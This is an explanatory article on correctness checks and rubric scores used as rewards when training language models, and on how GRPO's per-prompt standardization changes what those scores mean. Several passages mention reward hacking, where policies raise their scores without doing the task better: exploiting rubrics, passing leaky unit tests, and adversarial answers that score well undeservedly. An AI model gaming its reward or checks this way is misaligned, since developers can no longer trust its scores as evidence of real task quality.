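# Correctness Checks and Rubric Scores as Fixed-Meaning Rewards, and Why Training Standardizes Them Within Each Prompt

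## What is a reward with a fixed meaning, and what does group-based training do to it?

After a large language model has learned to continue text, its developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to questions, some procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. For the early chat models, the reward came mostly from a second model that had learned to imitate human preferences between answers. Newer training relies heavily on anchored rewards, whose values have a stated meaning that is supposed to be the same on every question. For example, a program compares the end of a calculation with the known solution and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Or another model, the judge, checks the answer against a written checklist, called a rubric, and the reward is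 the weighted share of items that the answer meets.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the most common algorithm for this kind of training, rescales each reward before using it. It collects several answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation, a measure of their spread. The two steps remove different information and have different effects. The subtraction removes the level of a score, meaning its position on the fixed scale, such as above or below the mark for a correct answer. The division removes the unit, meaning the size of a difference on that scale, such as 0.05 as opposed to 0.5.

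### How a reward changes a model

The model being trained is called the policy because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule for acting. Given a prompt, the text it has to answer, the policy assigns a probability to every possible answer. The model draws the words of its answer at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Each answer drawn this way is called a sampled answer.

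Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the whole family of policy-gradient algorithms to one product:

change in the model's parameters ∝ A × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a sampled answer, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to that answer. Moving the parameters in the direction ∇ log π(y | x) makes the answer more probable. The number A multiplies this move. A positive A makes the answer more likely, a negative A makes it less likely, and when A is zero the answer doesn't affect the update.

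The simplest choice for A is the reward r itself, and a short calculation shows why it works. The policy's expected reward on a prompt is the sum of π(y | x) × r(x, y) over all answers. Its gradient is the sum of r × ∇π, and because ∇π equals π × ∇ log π, this is the average of r × ∇ log π over answers drawn from the policy. The gradient can therefore be estimated by sampling some answers, scoring them and averaging r × ∇ log π, without enumerating all possible answers.

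Raw rewards can make training updates noisy. Suppose a scoring procedure gives poor answers 10 and good ones 11. Training then strongly pushes up the probability of every sampled answer, and poor answers become less likely only because good ones get a slightly stronger push when the policy samples them. That difference shows up over a million samples, but over eight, chance variation in which answers are sampled outweighs it. Subtracting a number b, the baseline, from every reward reduces this noise. With b = 10.5, the pushes become −0.5 for poor answers and +0.5 for good ones. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better an answer did than expected.

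A baseline b does not change the expected update. Its contribution is b times the average of ∇ log π, which is the gradient of the sum of all the answers' probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. This holds as long as b does not depend on the particular answer, but it can differ from prompt to prompt.

The simplest baselines that Lambert lists are the average reward over a whole batch of prompts and a moving average over time. With a single batch average, a right answer gets the same advantage whether the question is easy or hard. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the algorithm behind much of the early work on chat models, instead trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward that the policy can expect from the text so far. Using this prediction as the baseline reduces noise further by removing the differences between easy and hard prompts. The advantage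 then compares an answer with the policy's usual performance on that prompt. GRPO inherited this per-prompt comparison.

### A score with a free zero, and one without

For a reward model fitted to preferences, a separate standard for each prompt does no harm at all. The training data for such a model consist of pairs: two answers to the same prompt, and a record of which one a person or a judge preferred. The usual statistical model for these data is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that answer 1 wins as

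P(1 beats 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probability that the first answer wins depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 0.73 whether the answers score 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and both pairs fit those choices equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep-learning theory, states as a proposition that adding any constant that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. A learned score of 3 therefore need not mean the same thing on a cooking question as on a legal one.

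*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, defines two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. It shows that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and lead to the same best policy under the standard training objective, which favors high rewards and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Adding a constant to every r on a prompt multiplies all these terms by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. As the paper mentions, earlier projects had already used this freedom to shift their learned rewards to an average of zero on each prompt.

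Only the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. Doubling all the scores in the example would turn a difference of 1 into a difference of 2 and raise the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.88, and that prediction can be tested against the data. So even a preference model's scores have a unit determined by the data.

A correctness check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail on every prompt, so its zero point is fixed. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) lists the usual forms, which are comparing the output with a reference answer, running generated code against tests, and checking whether the output obeys a formatting rule. Adding 5 to all the scores on one prompt would preserve the ranking of its answers, but the resulting 5 and 6 would no longer mean fail and pass. Scores can also be compared across prompts. A 1 on one prompt and a 0 on another show that the policy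 succeeded on the first and failed on the second, which Bradley–Terry scores cannot show.

### Where GRPO came from

GRPO appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek about a language model for mathematics. Its main motive was economy. PPO's value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes up a great deal of memory and computation. It is also hard to train well, since the reward usually arrives only at the end of an answer while the value model has to make a prediction at every token, the small piece of text in which a language model writes. *DeepSeekMath* drops the value model, samples a group of answers to each question, and uses their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of answer i in a group of G answers is

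Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation is called centring, and applying the whole formula is called group standardization. The complete algorithm also assigns the same advantage to every token of an answer, limits how far one update can move the probabilities, and penalizes drift from the reference model.

Using the group's own average as a baseline slightly violates the earlier rule, because each answer contributes to the average it is measured against. This is harmless, since Lambert shows that averaging only the other answers, which satisfies the rule exactly, gives the same centred advantages multiplied by G/(G − 1), or 8/7 for a group of eight. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, rescales each prompt's update by a factor specific to that prompt, so it changes the expected update, which a proper baseline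 would not do.

The first version of GRPO used a learned reward model. In the main experiment of *DeepSeekMath*, the policy wrote 64 answers to each question, a reward model scored them, and the algorithm standardized the scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. The paper argues that a relative advantage suits reward models because they typically learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. This argument justifies subtracting the mean, since the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary, but the paper gives no separate argument for the division in its account of the algorithm. However, the training data for DeepSeek's reward model came from checking whether answers were correct, so even this learned score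 was based on a judgment with a fixed meaning.

A year later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) kept the formula but dropped the learned reward model for reasoning tasks. It describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason from rule-based rewards alone. One reward was for accuracy, which a program checked by matching the final answer or running test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for this work because it had found them open to reward hacking, where a policy learns to raise its score without doing the task better. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each. Average accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

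A later training stage for the full DeepSeek-R1 model mixed the two kinds of reward. Reasoning prompts kept their rule-based scores, while general prompts received scores from reward models, including a helpfulness model trained on preference pairs. DeepSeek limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps, again because it feared reward hacking. The same run therefore applied the same kind of training to scores with an arbitrary zero and scores with a fixed zero.

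Training now also standardizes rubric scores within each prompt. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which studies how much errors in the reward matter, trains a policy on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with a list of criteria for each. The policy writes eight answers per prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each rubric score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

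### The same 1, twice

If rewards are 0 or 1 and a share p of the answers in a group is correct, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Mroueh puts these into the GRPO formula and gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) for a right answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one. An answer's raw reward now only determines which of the two expressions applies to it.

Take two prompts with eight sampled answers each. On the first, six answers are correct; on the second, only one is.

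| | Raw reward | After centring | After group standardization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 correct: right answer | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| 6 of 8 correct: wrong answer | 0 | −0.75 | −1.73 |
| 1 of 8 correct: right answer | 1 | +0.875 | +2.65 |
| 1 of 8 correct: wrong answer | 0 | −0.125 | −0.38 |

Both right answers passed the same kind of check and earned the same 1, but after standardization the one on the hard prompt counts about four and a half times as much as the other. Most of the difference comes from subtracting the group's mean, which makes the rare success count 3.5 times as much as the common one. Dividing by the group's standard deviation adds a further factor of 1.3. For wrong answers the pattern is reversed, so a failure on the prompt that the policy usually gets right weighs −1.73, while a failure on the hard prompt counts for very little.

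Centring, shown in the middle column, shifts all the rewards in a group by the same amount, so the gap between a right and a wrong answer is still exactly 1 in both groups. After the division, the gap is 2.31 in one group and 3.02 in the other. With graded scores the change can be far larger. If four answers to a prompt score 0.50 on a rubric and four score 0.55, standardization turns those scores into −1 and +1. It does the same to four scores of 0.2 and four of 0.7.

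Chance also affects the standardized reward, because eight answers give only a rough estimate of the pass rate, the probability that the policy answers the prompt correctly. A policy with a true pass rate of 75% gets exactly six of eight right in about 31% of groups. With the same prompt, policy and check, each right answer receives +0.77 when five of the eight are right and +0.38 when seven are.

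Anchored rewards are expensive to make. Someone has to collect reference solutions, write tests, or draft criteria and pay for a judge to apply them, partly to get a number that means the same thing on every prompt. GRPO then replaces that number with one that depends on how the other answers in the group scored. *Direct Preference Optimization* shows that subtracting the group's mean does not change the best policy, because shifting all the rewards on a prompt by the same amount never does, whether or not they are anchored. This result does not extend to dividing by the group's standard deviation, since rescaling the rewards on a prompt changes the exponent r/β and therefore the best policy. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls GRPO the de facto standard for training language models to reason, but notes that why and when the division helps had remained unclear.

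## How do correctness checks and rubrics turn an answer into a score?

The simplest correctness check compares the policy's final answer with a known one. According to Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, the program usually finds the final answer in the policy's text, rewrites it in a standard form and compares the result with the reference. The comparison has to allow for different ways of writing the same quantity, since 0.5 is correct even if the reference is 1/2. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-stage comparison in the reward function for Skywork Open Reasoner 1, an open reasoning model. A library called Math-Verify parses the answer, which passes if the parsed text is identical to the reference. Otherwise, it passes only if the library's equivalence test finds that the two match. Another checker, which Xin examined, looks first for identical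 text, then for a number within 0.01% of the reference, and finally uses a computer algebra system to test whether the two expressions are equal. These details affect the reward, since the four checkers in Xin's audit accepted anywhere from 53.8% to 95.2% of correct answers that differed from the reference only in form.

Many different programs can solve the same coding problem, so a check on code runs the program instead of reading it. Each unit test gives the program an input and compares its output with the expected output. In the setup that Mroueh describes, all the tests together yield a single pass or fail. The reward could instead be the share of tests passed, which also has a fixed meaning. A program that passes nine of ten tests would get 0.9 under that rule, but it gets 0 under pass-or-fail scoring.

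Programs can also check whether an answer follows explicit instructions about form, such as a word limit, a required phrase or a particular layout. An answer can follow all of these instructions and still be wrong, so developers usually combine these checks with another reward. Mroueh notes that a language model can judge correctness when no reference answer exists, and the reward is still 1 or 0.

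### From a checklist to a number

Advice to a worried patient can't be compared with an answer key, because good advice has several parts and can take many forms. A rubric lists the parts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys how rubrics are used with language models and sorts them by how finely they divide quality. An analytic rubric grades a few dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, each on its own scale. An atomic rubric is a list of yes-or-no statements, and the judge only decides whether the answer does what each one describes.

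The standard formula takes atomic criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write the reward for an answer as

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

where k is the number of criteria, w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

For a medical example, take the case in Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of a medical benchmark. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes writes that her doctor wants to start her on insulin, but she is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar. The rubric has four positive criteria. Suppose an answer covers everything except her fear of needles:

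| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why patients need insulin | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | 7 | Yes | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 | No | 0 |
| Recommends consulting a professional about the dose | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Total | 22 | | 16 |

The reward is 16/22, or 0.73. If the answer had left out the advice about dosing instead, it would have scored 18/22, or 0.82. The weights set the unit of this scale because they determine how much each omission lowers the score.

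A correctness check uses the same formula with one criterion. If that criterion is "the final answer matches the reference" and its weight is 1, the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Gunjal and colleagues therefore describe verifiable rewards as a special case of rubric rewards. A correctness check gets its verdict from a program, which always gives the same result for the same answer, while a rubric usually relies on a judge model that can make mistakes.

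### Criteria that take points away

The insulin rubric also has two negative criteria: −8 points for inventing clinical information and −2 for an overly complex explanation. Putting negative weights into the basic formula would shrink the denominator, and a perfect answer could score above 1. HealthBench, the OpenAI benchmark from which the example's format comes, avoids this by counting only the positive points in the denominator. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, spell out the rule:

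s = (sum of the points of all criteria that apply to the answer) / (sum of the positive points)

If the answer that skipped the fear of needles also contains an invented fact, it scores (16 − 8)/22, or 0.36. An answer with faults and no merits gets a negative score. HealthBench averages these scores over all conversations and limits only the final average to the range from 0 to 1, so a harmful answer can offset part of a good answer's score in another conversation. HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, also adjusts each score for response length before averaging, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), which uses it to compare medical AI models.

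HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 distinct criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. By Inspect Evals' count, 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, and only 8% the quality of communication. A high score therefore mostly means that an answer contains the right medical content.

Another way to handle negative criteria is to award points for avoiding them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula of this kind for training. An answer earns a positive criterion's weight by meeting it, and the absolute value of a negative criterion's weight by not showing the fault. Dividing the points earned by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights keeps every score between 0 and 1. On the insulin rubric that sum is 32, and the two rules compare as follows.

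| Answer | HealthBench rule | Credit for avoided faults |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all four positive criteria, no faults | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Omits the fear of needles, no faults | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Omits the fear of needles, invents a fact | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Blank page | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Meets no positive criterion, shows both faults | −0.45 | 0.00 |

On this prompt, each number in the last column equals the HealthBench score times 22/32, plus 10/32. Group standardization cancels both the scaling and the added constant, so GRPO in its original form would compute the same advantages under either rule. Centring alone cancels only the constant, so the second rule would then give updates about 31% smaller. Under the second rule, a blank answer scores 0.31 on this prompt but would score 0 on a prompt whose rubric has no negative criteria.

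### Who does the adding

Gunjal and colleagues compare two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately and the formula combines the verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole rubric, with each item labeled by importance, and returns one grade from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1.

Explicit scores are easier to audit. A 0.73 on the insulin rubric comes with a list of the criteria that the answer met and missed, whereas a grade of 7 out of 10 doesn't correspond to any particular share of the weight. But someone has to choose the weights, and judging each criterion separately takes many calls to the judge. Inspect Evals estimates that a single HealthBench conversation can take 10 to 20. Implicit aggregation needs only one call, and the judge can consider how the criteria affect each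 other.

### The Rubrics as Rewards experiment

To test rubrics as a training signal, Gunjal and colleagues assembled about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. For each prompt, an OpenAI model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) wrote a separate rubric using the reference answer. The researchers asked for 7 to 20 items per rubric, and the rubrics averaged 7.5. Each item is labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall (a common mistake). For explicit aggregation, the researchers replaced these labels with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They worded the pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that an answer earns points by avoiding them.

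One of the medical prompts is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the dose in the reference answer is only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two essential items (applying the formula and recommending the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. An answer that applies the formula to the patient's data but then recommends the full 780 at once could get 1.0 for the formula and 0.7 for the data, which is a reward of 1.7/5.3, or 0.32, while a correctness check on the dose alone would give it 0.

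The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For each prompt it wrote 16 answers, GPT-4o-mini scored them, and GRPO updated the policy, for 300 steps in all. The team compared five rewards:

- a direct grade from 1 to 10, for which the judge saw only the prompt and the answer
- a grade from 1 to 10 for which the judge also saw a reference answer
- four generic criteria, the same for every prompt and equally weighted (correct, complete, concise and helpful)
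- the prompt's own rubric with explicit aggregation
- the prompt's own rubric with implicit aggregation

Implicit aggregation did best overall, with relative gains over direct grading of up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The generic criteria did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics because, according to the paper, they miss what each prompt requires. Explicit aggregation beat the untrained model, but the paper describes the method's fixed weights as potentially brittle.

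A second experiment trained on HealthBench itself. The team held out 1,000 of its prompts for testing and trained on about 3,500 of the others, which already had rubrics written by physicians.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Direct grade | 23.9% |
| Grade with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Synthetic rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
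| Synthetic rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Much of the improvement over direct grading seems to come from the information in the reference answers. Showing the judge a reference answer adds 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric adds another 4.2. The 1.1-point gap between synthetic and human rubrics is too small to rank them. In a separate set of runs, synthetic rubrics that o3-mini also wrote from reference answers reached 37.2%.

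All the rubric scores in this table come from implicit aggregation, so they show that a judge gives more useful grades when it has a rubric, but they don't test the weighted sum. The separate runs also cast some doubt on how much the weights matter, because the number of criteria apparently made more difference than their importance labels. Removing the labels gave 38.8%, slightly more than the full rubrics, while keeping only the essential items lowered the score to 34.9%.

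Rubrics also helped when the judge was weak. With Qwen-7B-Instruct as the judge, implicit aggregation produced a policy that scored 26.7%, compared with 22.0% for direct grading. With the 14-billion-parameter version of the same judge, the two methods produced policies with nearly equal scores, 25.0% and 24.9%.

*Autorubric* (2026), which presents a framework for rubric-based evaluation, provides evidence for judging criteria separately. It used per-criterion scores to train a model with 4 billion parameters on prompts with complex instructions, averaging 7.4 yes-or-no criteria per prompt. The mean rubric score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. These results are somewhat optimistic because the same 81 prompts were also used to choose the best version of the model.

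HealthBench scores have risen considerably since the first of these experiments. *RubricHub*, which introduces a dataset of about 110,000 machine-written rubrics, reports that Qwen3-14B, a newer and larger policy, scored 69.3 after training first on answers selected using rubrics and then with rubric rewards.

Gunjal and colleagues say that dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable across prompts whose rubrics differ in length or weights. Without the division, a perfect answer would score 5.3 on the bicarbonate prompt and perhaps 8 on another. But all 16 answers to a prompt share the same total weight, so it cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, leaving the advantages unchanged.

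### When a sum is too simple

In a weighted sum, strength on one criterion can offset failure on another, so the dangerous bicarbonate answer gets almost a third of the credit. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) try to correct this in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* with a system called Rubicon, which has more than 10,000 rubrics written by people and language models. Its rubrics are mostly analytic. Each dimension has a description, an ordered set of levels with a score for each, and a weight. For instance, one rubric for a plain narrative style has the judge grade voice, ideas and language from 1 to 5.

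Rubicon starts from the weighted sum and modifies it with several rules:

- A veto cancels the rewards from all other dimensions if the answer fails a critical one. The team used this against answers that exploited the rubric.
- Saturation reduces the extra reward for doing better on a dimension where the answer is already strong, which favors balanced answers.
- Interaction terms let the value of one dimension depend on another.
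- A nonlinear mapping stretches differences between high scores, where good answers would otherwise be hard to tell apart.

The last rule deliberately lets a gap of 0.05 between two excellent answers count for more than the same gap between two mediocre ones. Rubicon also used the level of the scores, but to select prompts before training. It had the base model answer the candidate prompts and kept only those whose scores fell in a middle range, because very high scores leave little to learn and very low ones may indicate bad data.

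With just over 5,000 training samples, this procedure raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's average score on seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following from 65.3 to 70.5. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 averaged 68.1. Qwen3-30B-A3B's score fell by 1.9 points on one of the seven, the instruction-following test IFEval. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the aggregation rules, because the rubrics, the data selection and the order of training stages all contributed to the result.

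A sum also doesn't show which criteria an answer met. On the insulin rubric, an answer that explains the need for insulin and addresses the fear of needles earns 5 + 6 points, and one that covers safety monitoring and dosing advice earns 7 + 4, so both score 0.5. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with a statistical model from educational testing, which uses the pattern of verdicts to estimate one underlying quality. Each criterion has a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones. A trained network predicts both from the prompt and the criterion's text. The method assumes that all the criteria reflect the same quality, which is plausible for the steps of a proof but less so for a rubric that mixes medical accuracy with tone.

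### Combining a rubric, a grade and a program

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combine rubric criteria, an overall grade and executable checks in one reward. Before training, GPT-5 writes a weighted rubric for each prompt, and a smaller model extracts explicit requirements, such as a word limit, and turns them into short programs. Both steps use only the prompt, without a reference answer. Each answer then gets up to three scores between 0 and 1:

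- The rubric score, s_r, is the weighted share from the standard formula, except that the judge can also answer "part", which counts as 0.5.
- The global score, s_g, is an overall grade out of 10, divided by 10. The judge gives it without seeing the rubric.
- The code score, s_c, is the share of the executable checks that the answer passes.

The combined reward is

R = (s_r + s_c + α s_g) / (2 + α)

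with α as the weight of the overall grade. If a prompt has no requirement that a program can check, the code score drops out and the reward is (s_r + α s_g) / (1 + α).

Suppose an answer has a rubric score of 0.8 and an overall grade of 5 out of 10, and passes one of two checks. With α = 1, its reward is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.60. Passing the other check would raise the reward to 0.77. On a prompt with ten checks, one more pass would add only 0.03 to the reward, because each passed check counts for less in the code score when the prompt has more checks.

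The scale also changes during training. Weng and colleagues gradually lower α because they expect the overall grade to be most useful early on, when answers are still weak. As α approaches zero, the example answer's reward rises from 0.60 to 0.65, although the answer is the same. Comparisons within a group remain fair because all its answers are scored with the same α, but a reward of 0.65 late in training isn't quite equivalent to a reward of 0.65 at the start.

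The three scores contribute differently to ranking answers and to training. On RewardBench v2, which tests whether a reward ranks better answers above worse ones, the rubric alone scored 77.0 and the overall grade alone 80.0. Together they scored 84.7, and the code checks added only 0.4. In training, the code checks added more than the overall grade did. A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 40.3 on two instruction-following tests and a writing test before training. Training with the rubric alone raised the average to 47.2, adding the overall grade raised it to 47.8, and adding the code checks as well raised it to 49.9. Most of the gain from the code checks came on IFEval, which uses the kind of instructions a program can check.

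All four policies that Weng and colleagues trained improved with the full reward, gaining 4.7 to 8.7 points on average across five benchmarks. They tested dividing by the standard deviation but dropped it, and trained with centring alone.

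## Does the same score mean the same thing on different prompts?

A scoring formula does the same arithmetic on every prompt, but that doesn't make its results comparable. Calling a reward anchored can mean any of three things:

1. The same label means the same event. A 1 stands for "correct" on every prompt.
2. The same level means the same quality. An answer that scores 0.6 on one prompt is as good as an answer that scores 0.6 on another.
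3. The same difference is worth the same. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 is as valuable on one prompt as on any other.

For a correctness check that never errs, the first claim holds by construction. The second holds only if quality means nothing more than a right final answer, since a careful derivation and a lucky guess both get 1. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in such rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that if a developer wants valid reasoning, rewarding a right answer reached through flawed steps is a scoring error. The third claim depends on the developer's goals. Turning a fail into a pass always adds 1, but that gain is worth the same on every prompt only to a developer who wants the highest average accuracy, not to one who mainly wants the hardest problems solved.

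With a rubric, the first claim holds for individual criteria, because "met" always means that the answer does what the criterion describes. A total score of 1 means that the answer met every criterion in its rubric, and each prompt has a different rubric. Whether the second and third claims hold depends on who wrote the rubric and how.

### Two rubrics for one question

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue. A lenient five-point rubric gives one point each for mentioning sunlight, the atmosphere, and scattering, for stating that blue light scatters more than red, and for explaining red sunsets. A strict five-point rubric gives one point each for stating how scattering depends on wavelength, for calculating that blue light scatters about six times as strongly as deep red, and for explaining why the sky isn't violet, why clouds are white, and why sunsets are red.

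| Answer | Lenient rubric | Demanding rubric |
|---|---|---|
| States that the atmosphere scatters sunlight, and stops there | 0.6 | 0 |
| Adds the wavelength law, the factor of six and the reason the sky isn't violet | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Two answers both score 0.6 under different rubrics, although one never addresses the color blue and the other would satisfy a physics teacher. If the rubrics belonged to two different prompts, a reader couldn't tell from the scores alone that the answers differed this much.

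The weights matter as much as the choice of criteria, because they affect both the level of the scores and the unit. If the author of the lenient rubric raises the weight of "blue light scatters more than red" from 1 to 6, the weak answer drops from 0.6 to 0.3 and the strong one rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Leaving out the sunsets now lowers a score by 0.1 instead of 0.2.

Rescaling makes scores only a little more comparable across prompts. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning with expert-written rubrics, starts from the HealthBench rule and normalizes the scores further when it compares categories of criteria. This is meant to make prompts more comparable when their positive and negative criteria differ in number and size. It also makes it matter less whether an author lists a fault as a negative criterion or its absence as a positive one. Normalizing gives the scales the same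 endpoints, but it doesn't correct for some rubrics being more lenient than others.

When a model writes the rubrics, what a score means also depends partly on chance. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tested several generated rubrics for each of 45 hard tasks against adversarial answers, written to score well without deserving it. When Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote the rubrics, 27 of the 45 tasks had some rubrics that such answers could exploit and some that they couldn't.

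### How often answer checkers are wrong

Even the first claim holds only as far as the checker is accurate. A false positive is a wrong answer that passes, and a false negative is a right answer that fails. If a share a of wrong answers passes and a share b of right answers fails, a policy with a true pass rate of p earns an average reward of

a + (1 − a − b) × p

which follows from the error model that Gupta and Joshi use. False positives raise the level. Both kinds of error shrink the unit, because the expected gap between a right and a wrong answer is 1 − a − b instead of 1. Scores stay comparable across prompts only if a and b are similar everywhere.

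They aren't. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the survey reports a rule-based checker with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, and a model acting as judge with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. On general science questions, rule-based checkers accept only 35% to 58% of right answers. For a policy that truly gets half its answers right, these rates would give the following (the last row takes the best case and assumes no false positives):

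| Check | Average reward at p = 0.5 | Expected gap between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, competition math | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Model judge, competition math | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Rules, general science | 0.29 | 0.58 |

The rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *TinyV* (2025) traced such rejections in a large math dataset to differences in language, formatting and notation, and Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected answers in that audit were correct. In Xin's audit, most of the errors came from a trailing period or a line break, and simple clean-up code would prevent them. Xin also found that one checker wrongly accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or larger. The same miscount can therefore pass or fail depending on the size of the problem's correct answer.

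Less structured answers are harder to match. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers recognized fewer than 60% of right answers in a varied dataset drawn from the web, and reports a resulting gap of 3.6 points in the trained policies.

Errors also cluster on particular prompts. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of the right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. With a verifier like that, a low score on a hard problem reflects both the policy's mistakes and the verifier's. The share of wrong answers the cited verifier rejected also fell from 68% to 17% when the answers came from stronger models. That measurement comes from outside reinforcement learning, so it only suggests what could happen as a policy improves.

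Unit tests tend to err in the other direction, because a program can pass a finite set of tests and still fail on other inputs. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) acknowledges this about its own "error-free" baseline. The share of passing programs that are wrong varies. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a review of 216 bug fixes that passed their tests but differed from the reference solution, of which 4 (1.85%) were wrong. It also cites a false-positive rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101 for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems.

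*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines how such errors are distributed across prompts by comparing two training runs of a small coding model on the same basic Python tasks. One run used the original tests as the reward, and the other used a much larger set of extra tests. The false positives came from particular tasks, whose tests accepted the same wrong programs every time. The share of false positives was 43.8 percentage points higher on tasks that an audit before training had marked as leaky than on clean tasks. Only 47.57% of the suspect programs were actually wrong, so the larger test set also made mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that the leaky tests added 8.37 points to the training reward and left accuracy on held-out problems practically unchanged. A 1 on a leaky task is therefore weaker evidence of a correct program than a 1 on a clean task, and the reward alone isn't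 enough to tell the two apart.

### How steady a judge's grades are

Unlike a program, a judge model may grade the same answer differently each time. Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) measured this variation in *ODRPO*, which proposes splitting grades into yes-or-no thresholds for training. They had Qwen2.5-7B write eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a broad collection of user requests. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, then graded every answer 16 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

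They summarized the results with Kendall's W, which measures how well the 16 rankings of the same eight answers agree. It is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if there is no overall agreement. The median over the 1,000 prompts was 0.614, and Patel and colleagues suggest that stable training needs about 0.9. For 16 rankings, a W of 0.614 corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.59 between any two of them. Part of the disagreement may be harmless, since eight answers from one model can be so similar that their order hardly matters. But the grades also varied, and for some answers their standard deviation reached about 4.5, close to the largest possible on a scale from 1 to 10. The same text could get a 2 on one reading and a 10 on the next.

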